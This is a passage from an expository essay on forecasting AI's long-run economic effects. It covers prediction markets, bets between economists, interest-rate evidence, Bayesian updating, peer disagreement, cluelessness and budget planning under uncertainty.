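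Dai and colleagues avoid this problem by using market prices. They had eight AI models propose cruxes for 293 questions on Polymarket, a betting site, and measured how far the odds moved once each crux had an answer. More capable models proposed better cruxes, but even the best models of early 2026 only narrowly beat a baseline that used randomly chosen moments. Good cruxes are hard to find even when the main question resolves within months.

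### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

Some questions about 2100 may have no good crux. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes rewarding people for predicting what another group of forecasters will say. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why this might produce honest forecasts. If two teams can't communicate and each expects the other to aim for the truth, the best way to match the other team is to work out the most accurate answer.

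In the first of their two studies, Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives on questions whose answers could be checked. Those rewarded for predicting others' forecasts were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting events, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that rewarding people for predicting others' forecasts makes them try. The Forecasting Research Institute later used this method in its existential risk tournament for questions that won't resolve for decades.

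The method also rewards errors that everyone shares. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to put explosive growth at 40% but knows that the other group will say 5%. If the penalty is the squared difference from the other group's answer, it is 0.35², or about 0.12, for reporting 40% and zero for reporting 5%. The forecaster will say 5%, and the tournament will lose its most useful information. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 would have scored very well if they had been judged against one another. The real outcome eventually exposed their mistake, which can't happen in time for a question about 2100. Success on short-run questions is therefore only weak evidence that the method works on long-run ones, where forecasters have had no feedback to correct their shared assumptions.

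### Two bets about progress

A bet forces both sides to agree on exact terms. The most famous bet about long-run progress began in 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make resources scarce, while the economist Julian Simon expected human ingenuity to make them more plentiful. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the total price rose faster than inflation by 1990, Simon would pay them the difference; otherwise they would pay him. The world's population grew by about 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

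Simon was also lucky with the dates. Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski reran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 in *Luck or Skill?* (2010), and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of them. Prices in 1980 were high after a decade of commodity booms, so they had more room to fall. The 61% is also weak evidence for Ehrlich's view, because the periods overlap. A little over a century contains only about ten separate decades, and winning six out of ten could easily happen by chance.

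Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about whether people's lives would get better, and metal prices were a poor measure of that. In the mid-1990s Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on 15 mostly environmental trends. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy. He compared their offer to betting on the condition of a running track when the argument was about how fast the athletes would run. Bets about AI have the same problem when people use growth as a measure of flourishing.

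The economists Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson have a bet that is closer to the AI dispute. Brynjolfsson predicts that US productivity growth in private nonfarm business will average more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029, and Gordon bets that it won't. *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021) summarises Gordon's case that the slow growth of recent decades is not temporary, and that there was little growth before 1800 and might be little in the future.

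Brynjolfsson is well ahead, with US productivity growing about 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For the average to finish at or below 1.8%, growth would have to slow sharply, to about 0.8% a year or less, for the remaining three and a quarter years. That is possible, since US productivity grew about that slowly in the early 2010s. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, by a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson, notes that even Brynjolfsson is not yet claiming victory.

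If Brynjolfsson wins, that will be evidence against Gordon's version of stagnation. It will be much weaker evidence for accelerating growth over steady growth, because the 1.8% threshold is below the post-war average, and someone who expected nothing unusual from AI could comfortably have taken Brynjolfsson's side. A win also won't show that AI was the cause. A 4% threshold would have tested acceleration better, but Gordon would have been so likely to win that few people would have bet against him.

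### Interest rates as a market forecast

Anyone who buys a 30-year bond is also taking a position on the long run. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, long-term interest rates would be much higher. People who expect to be far richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them more. In the standard model, the interest rate after inflation is

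$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person, and γ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% implies a rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. An expected catastrophe would raise rates too, because savings are useless to the dead. High rates therefore couldn't show whether investors expected flourishing or extinction, but low rates count against a firm expectation of either.

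In 2025, 30-year US government bonds that protect against inflation paid roughly 2.5%. This is strong evidence that most investors were not confident of explosive growth within 30 years. It is much weaker evidence about whether they gave it a modest chance. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that AI will make everyone so rich, or so dead, that a bond's final payment is worth almost nothing to them. They will then pay 10% less for the bond. Over 30 years, that raises its annual yield by only

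$$\frac{-\ln(0.9)}{30}\approx 0.35\%$$

If the chance were 50%, the increase would be 2.3 percentage points. Ordinary events can hide an increase of a third of a point. For example, the real yield on ten-year US bonds rose by about 2.5 points between the end of 2021 and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

The model also assumes that the people who save will share in the growth. If workers expect to lose their jobs to AI while profits rise sharply, they may save more out of fear, which pushes interest rates down. Rates could then be low even if many people expected rapid growth. This objection is strongest for futures in which growth comes without flourishing.

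Investors may also be wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reply that anyone who knows better could profit by betting on higher rates, and that such bets would pay off once other investors agreed, possibly years before the technology arrived. That gives traders a reason to think about AI, but a fund that bets ten years too early may lose its clients before it is proved right. Even a large rise in rates would be ambiguous evidence of future growth, because AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not the growth comes.

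## Weighing the evidence together

A bond price, an expert survey and a growth model can each justify a small change in someone's beliefs about the long run. To combine them, a person needs a starting probability for each trajectory and an estimate of how much each piece of evidence adds to the earlier ones.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule works for three possibilities much as it does for two. Each trajectory's updated probability is its starting probability times the chance of seeing the evidence if that trajectory is the true one, divided by the sum of these products for all three. This division makes the updated probabilities add up to 1.

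Suppose someone initially gives stagnation a 20% chance, steady growth 60% and accelerating growth 20%, and then learns that AI has been improving very fast. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Trajectory | Starting probability | Chance of fast AI progress | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Steady growth | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
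| Accelerating growth | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The chance of accelerating growth rises to 30%, and the chance of stagnation falls by the same amount. Steady growth stays at 60% because the evidence was exactly as likely under steady growth as it was overall.

The next piece of evidence is the growth in US output per hour, about 2.3% a year since 2019. If this had a 30% chance under stagnation and a 50% chance under each of the other trajectories, the probabilities become about 6% for stagnation, 63% for steady growth and 31% for accelerating growth. Stagnation again becomes less likely, but steady growth is still twice as likely as accelerating growth.

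### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that instead of looking at productivity, the person reads that experts now expect more from AI. The person treats this as a second, independent piece of evidence with the same likelihoods as before (0.3, 0.6 and 0.9). The probability they give to accelerating growth then rises from 30% to about 41%.

But if the experts changed their minds only because they saw the same AI progress, the person has counted that progress twice. The correct formula for two pieces of evidence is

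$$P(H\mid E_1,E_2)\propto P(H)\times P(E_1\mid H)\times P(E_2\mid H,E_1)$$

The last term is the chance of the second item given the trajectory and the first item. Once AI has improved fast, experts who are only reacting to that progress will raise their expectations whatever the economy later does. The last term is then the same for all three trajectories, and the probability of accelerating growth stays at 30%. If the experts also know something that the person doesn't, the last term might be 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the three trajectories, which would raise the probability of accelerating growth to 34%.

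Different methods of forecasting AI timelines can agree without being independent evidence. RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reports that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between surveys held a year apart. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in between. The review argues that the signal is stronger because prediction markets and models based on computing power, which it calls independent methods, moved the same way. It overstates their independence, because survey respondents and market traders follow the same AI news, and many of them have read the same models.

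One way to check whether two pieces of evidence overlap is to ask whether a single mistake would make both misleading. If benchmarks exaggerate how useful AI is, then benchmark trends, expert opinion based on those trends, and market prices based on that opinion will all be too optimistic. AI companies' revenue might not be misleading in the same way, since customers can stop paying if AI isn't useful to them.

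Double counting can also favour steady growth. Someone might treat the 2% trend, a growth model fitted to that trend and a survey of economists who know the trend as three separate reasons to expect steady growth.

### Who carries the burden of proof?

The starting probabilities can matter more than the evidence. Given the same news about AI progress, someone who starts with 20% on stagnation, 75% on steady growth and 5% on accelerating growth ends with 8% on accelerating growth. Someone who starts with 10%, 40% and 50% ends with 62.5%.

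Fisher and Severini think the heavier burden of proof falls on people who expect AI to transform society. They have to argue that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. If each of these claims has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all three together have a 34% chance. Strong transformationalists have to be certain of all three. The record of steady growth since 1870, the best growth data available, also supports the skeptics.

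This is a good argument against confident predictions of transformation, but it applies less well to accelerating growth. A machine that did useful research would speed up growth whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent. Acceleration also doesn't require history to continue unchanged, since it would itself be a break with the past 150 years. Fisher and Severini hold skeptics to the same standard, objecting that people who fit an S-curve to the whole of history have assumed the slowdown they are trying to explain.

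The best reply is that a forecast of another century of 2% growth also needs justification. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that US growth has run well above the rate it can sustain in the long run for more than 50 years, because education levels rose, people moved into jobs that suited them better, and a growing share of the workforce did research. None of these trends can continue forever. Population growth, the only lasting source of growth in Jones's accounting, contributed about 0.3 percentage points of the 2%. At 0.3% a year, incomes rise by about a third in a century, whereas at 2% they rise sevenfold. Anyone who expects 2% growth to continue therefore has to explain what will replace the temporary sources, and AI is one candidate.

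Steady growth would also change the world a great deal. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the historian Ian Morris's point that if the world economy keeps growing at 3.5% a year, it will be about 30 times larger in a century. Morris thinks the world lacks the resources to do 30 times as much of what it does now, so even steady growth would need radically different technology.

Growth has accelerated over the long run. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to these data reaches infinity in 2047. Davidson doesn't take that date literally, but thinks it would be strange to rule out another increase in the growth rate after only 120 years of steady growth. He gives more weight to the recent trend when forecasting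 the near future, and more to the longer record when forecasting the distant future.

However, the early figures in the longer record are rough. The record supports future acceleration only if AI can restore the feedback from output to ideas, which broke when families became smaller, and whether AI can do this is disputed. Davidson also considers stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will probably slow growth in the number of researchers.

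Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), collects several starting points, which differ enormously.

| Starting point | What it implies |
|---|---|
| Humanity's future is as long as its past, and any century could be the most important one | A 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 chance that it is this one |
| There is a 10% chance that a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation begins within 10,000 years | About a 1 in 1,000 chance per century |
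| People have tried and failed to build AGI since 1956 | About a 20% chance of AGI by 2100 |
| The growth record of all history continues | Explosive growth by 2043–65 |

These starting points answer different questions. Growth could double without making this the most important century in history, and AGI could arrive without doubling growth. The third is the closest to a starting point for a claim about AI itself. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two thirds, and moving from 20% to two thirds requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8. That is a demanding requirement, but a few independent pieces of good evidence could meet it. Moving from 1 in 1,000 to even odds would require a ratio of 999.

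Stagnation, steady growth and accelerating growth all need supporting evidence, because their probabilities have to add up to 100% and any probability taken from one has to go to the others. How much evidence a forecast needs depends mostly on its horizon. Someone who predicts acceleration within five years has to explain why growth will depart from a trend that simple models forecast fairly well. Those models have no good record of forecasting as far ahead as 2100, so someone who is 95% sure of steady growth at that date needs nearly as much evidence as someone who is 95% sure of acceleration.

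### When informed people still disagree

Two people can share all their evidence, reason carefully and still disagree. Philosophers call them peers if they are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since either could have made the mistake. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a similar view, that people should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own. On this view, if one peer gives accelerating growth a 5% probability and the other gives it 25%, both should move to about 15%, or to about 12% if they take the geometric mean of their odds.

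Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores what the evidence actually supports. Suppose it supports 10%, and one person correctly says 10% while the other says 50%. If they split the difference, both end up at 30%, and the one who reasoned well has become less accurate. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly argues that the right belief depends on both the original evidence and the fact that a peer disagrees. This is hard to apply because the person who misread the evidence usually feels just as sure as the one who read it correctly.

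Elga accepts that his view has less force in messy disputes. An economist and an AI researcher who disagree about growth in 2050 probably also disagree about robots, benchmarks and how firms adopt technology. Each therefore already thinks the other is wrong about many related matters, and may not regard the other as a peer. This is a fair description of the AI debate, but both sides can use this reasoning to dismiss each other, which makes standing firm too easy. It is also hard to say who the experts are, since, as Karnofsky points out, no field is devoted to these questions.

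Forecasting records support moving some way towards other people's views, since combining forecasts improved accuracy in both the 2022 existential risk tournament and Tetlock's 25-year study. But averaging can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and the tournament's forecasts of AI progress were generally too low. One can also defer to different people on different parts of a question. The domain experts' better record of forecasting AI test results is a reason to move towards their views on what AI will be able to do. It is a much weaker reason to adopt their views on growth, especially since economists disagree mostly about AI's effects and hardly at all about its progress.

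### One probability or a range?

Someone who has heard all these arguments may feel that no single probability is right. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explores the idea that such a person should hold a set of probabilities instead. On this view, if the evidence doesn't favour any one figure between 5% and 25% over the others, the person's belief is the whole range.

The difficulty is in deciding what to do. Imagine a programme that costs $10 million and is worth $100 million if growth accelerates, but nothing otherwise. At 5% it loses $5 million on average, and at 25% it gains $15 million. Greaves considers three rules for such cases:

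- Under the liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better at every probability in the range. The person may fund the programme or not.
- Under the restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better at any probability in the range. Neither choice is permissible.
- Under the supervaluational rule, when the probabilities disagree about whether an option is best, it is indeterminate whether that option is permissible.

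If the programme cost only $4 million, it would be worth funding even at 5%, and all three rules would lead to the same choice. A range is therefore useful for checking whether a disagreement affects a decision.

Elga argues against using ranges of probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose one bet pays $15 if growth accelerates and costs $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet pays $15 if growth doesn't accelerate and costs $10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But someone whose range is 10% to 80% could turn down the first because the chance of acceleration might be 10%, then turn down the second because it might be 80%. Elga thinks no rational person would pass up both. Defenders of ranges can reply that people should judge the two bets together, but they need a rule beyond the range itself to require this.

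A single number avoids this problem, and forecasters need one for scoring. But it can hide how little evidence supports it. Two people may both say 15%, one after studying hundreds of similar cases and the other because they could not choose between 5% and 25%. The second person should expect to revise their estimate much more when new evidence arrives.

### Reasons that cannot be weighed

The hardest cases for any of these methods involve what Greaves calls complex cluelessness. She contrasts it with a simpler kind, as when someone stops to help an old lady across the road. Stopping delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children some couples conceive and eventually much of history. These effects almost certainly don't cancel out. But for every story in which helping her leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does, so the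 unknown effects add nothing to the *expected* difference between the two choices and the person can ignore them.

Complex cases lack this symmetry because there are specific reasons to think that one option has better long-run effects, different reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out malaria nets. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect population size, and there are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. Having arguments on both sides does not justify assigning a 50% probability that giving out nets has better long-run effects than not doing so.

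Government support for AI in science could be another such case. AlphaFold drew biologists to neglected proteins, which might speed up discovery for decades. But AI-based papers cluster around popular topics, and research teams that use AI have fewer beginners, which might leave the next generation of scientists with fewer ideas and less skill. Better data could show how large each effect is now, but not how the effects will compare in 2070.

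Greaves is cautious about how much this matters. People face the same problem when they choose a career or decide whether to have children, and few think it makes a sensible choice impossible. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. If so, people can't safely ignore even the effects of helping someone across a road.

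### Putting numbers on fading influence

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney shows how much people can calculate despite such uncertainty. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. The obvious objection is that nobody can predict those effects, and Tarsney quantifies this objection.

He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. The alternative is to reduce the chance that humanity dies out in the next thousand years. Its benefit lasts only until some event makes it irrelevant, such as a later catastrophe that would have killed everyone anyway. If these events happen at a rate *r* per year, the chance that the benefit survives for *t* years is $e^{-rt}$. For a humanity that stays on Earth, the value of the second option is

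$$EV = p\,v\int_0^{T} e^{-rt}\,dt \approx \frac{pv}{r}$$

Here *p* is how much the money raises the chance of survival, *v* is the yearly value of civilisation and *T* is when the Earth becomes uninhabitable. The approximation holds if *r* is not too small.

To estimate *p*, Tarsney assumes that humanity would raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours, so *p* is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He sets *v* at 6 billion years of healthy life per year, which is 600,000 times the benefit of the health programmes. Multiplying *p* by 600,000 gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the long-term option is better only if *r* is below about that value per year. The benefit would have to last for tens of millions of years. If humanity settles other stars, the value at stake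 keeps growing and the threshold rises to about 1.35 × 10⁻⁴, or roughly one such event every 7,400 years.

The thresholds depend heavily on the other inputs. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁰ and future civilisation on Earth is worth a hundred times as much, the Earth-bound threshold rises to 0.006. Tarsney therefore also considers giving optimistic assumptions only a small probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of space settlement, combined with a 1 in 1,000 chance that *r* is then a millionth or less, makes the long-term option worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes. But nearly all of that value comes from possibilities with a combined chance of one in a million, and many people doubt that decisions should rest on such remote chances. One reviewer of the paper suggested that the chance of Tarsney's most extravagant space scenario might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

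The method is useful for shorter horizons too. Suppose a government sets up an AI institution and thinks the institution's influence is equally likely to fade at 1% or 5% a year. After 50 years, either 61% or 8% of the influence is left, for an average of 34%. A steady fade of 2.1% a year would leave the same amount, and that rate is well below the 3% average of the two. After 200 years the equivalent rate is only 1.3%, because almost all the remaining influence comes from the case where it fades slowly. Someone who used the 3% average would therefore undervalue lasting effects.

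However, the formula can't handle complex cluelessness, because it assumes that the money makes things better, so that *p* is positive. If nobody can tell whether an AI policy helps or harms the long run, a precise estimate of how quickly its effects fade isn't enough to decide whether to adopt it.

### Acting before the dispute is settled

Many decisions, such as how a government plans its budget, don't require choosing between the trajectories. The table gives invented benefits, in billions of dollars, for three budget plans. The last column uses the probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30% from the worked example.

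| Plan | Stagnation | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the expected gains from AI now | −20 | −5 | +15 | −0.5 |
| Cut spending in case growth stops | +4 | −2 | −2 | −1.4 |
| Plan for 2% growth, and spend more only when revenue arrives | −1 | +3 | +10 | +4.7 |

The flexible plan is the best choice for anyone who puts the probability of accelerating growth below about 62% and that of stagnation below 50%. An economist who puts 5% on acceleration and an AI researcher who puts 50% on it can both support the plan without changing their estimates. If growth does accelerate, however, the government gains $5 billion less than it would have by spending early. Some decisions also have no flexible option. For example, a country can't build half a power station and wait to see how much electricity its data centres will need.

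A flexible plan also needs a rule for when to change course. If people agree on a trigger in advance, they can't explain away the evidence once it arrives. RAND's review recommends concrete, observable triggers. For example, planners who assume that AGI is far off should reconsider if AI can complete multi-week software projects by itself, or if it largely automates more than half of AI research. The first trigger may be met soon. If METR's 27-hour time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in the spring of 2027.

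The trigger has to suit the decision. If AI can complete long software projects, that is a reason to revise plans for AI safety but a poor reason to raise a forecast of tax revenue. For a budget, a better trigger might be US productivity growth averaging more than 3% over three years. Suppose that has a 60% chance under accelerating growth, 10% under steady growth and 2% under stagnation. Starting again from 30% for accelerating growth, 60% for steady growth and 10% for stagnation, the chance of accelerating growth would rise to about 74% if the trigger were met and fall to 16% if it weren't. About a quarter of the times the trigger was met, growth would not be accelerating, so the government should tie it to measures it can reverse, such as temporary spending.

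A trigger based on a three-year average can't warn of a takeoff that lasts 18 months. The automation of AI research would be an earlier sign, and RAND's review recommends that the leading AI companies track it because they are best placed to do so. But they may not want to share figures that could bring in regulators or help their competitors. Governments will need access to those figures before they can rely on this trigger.
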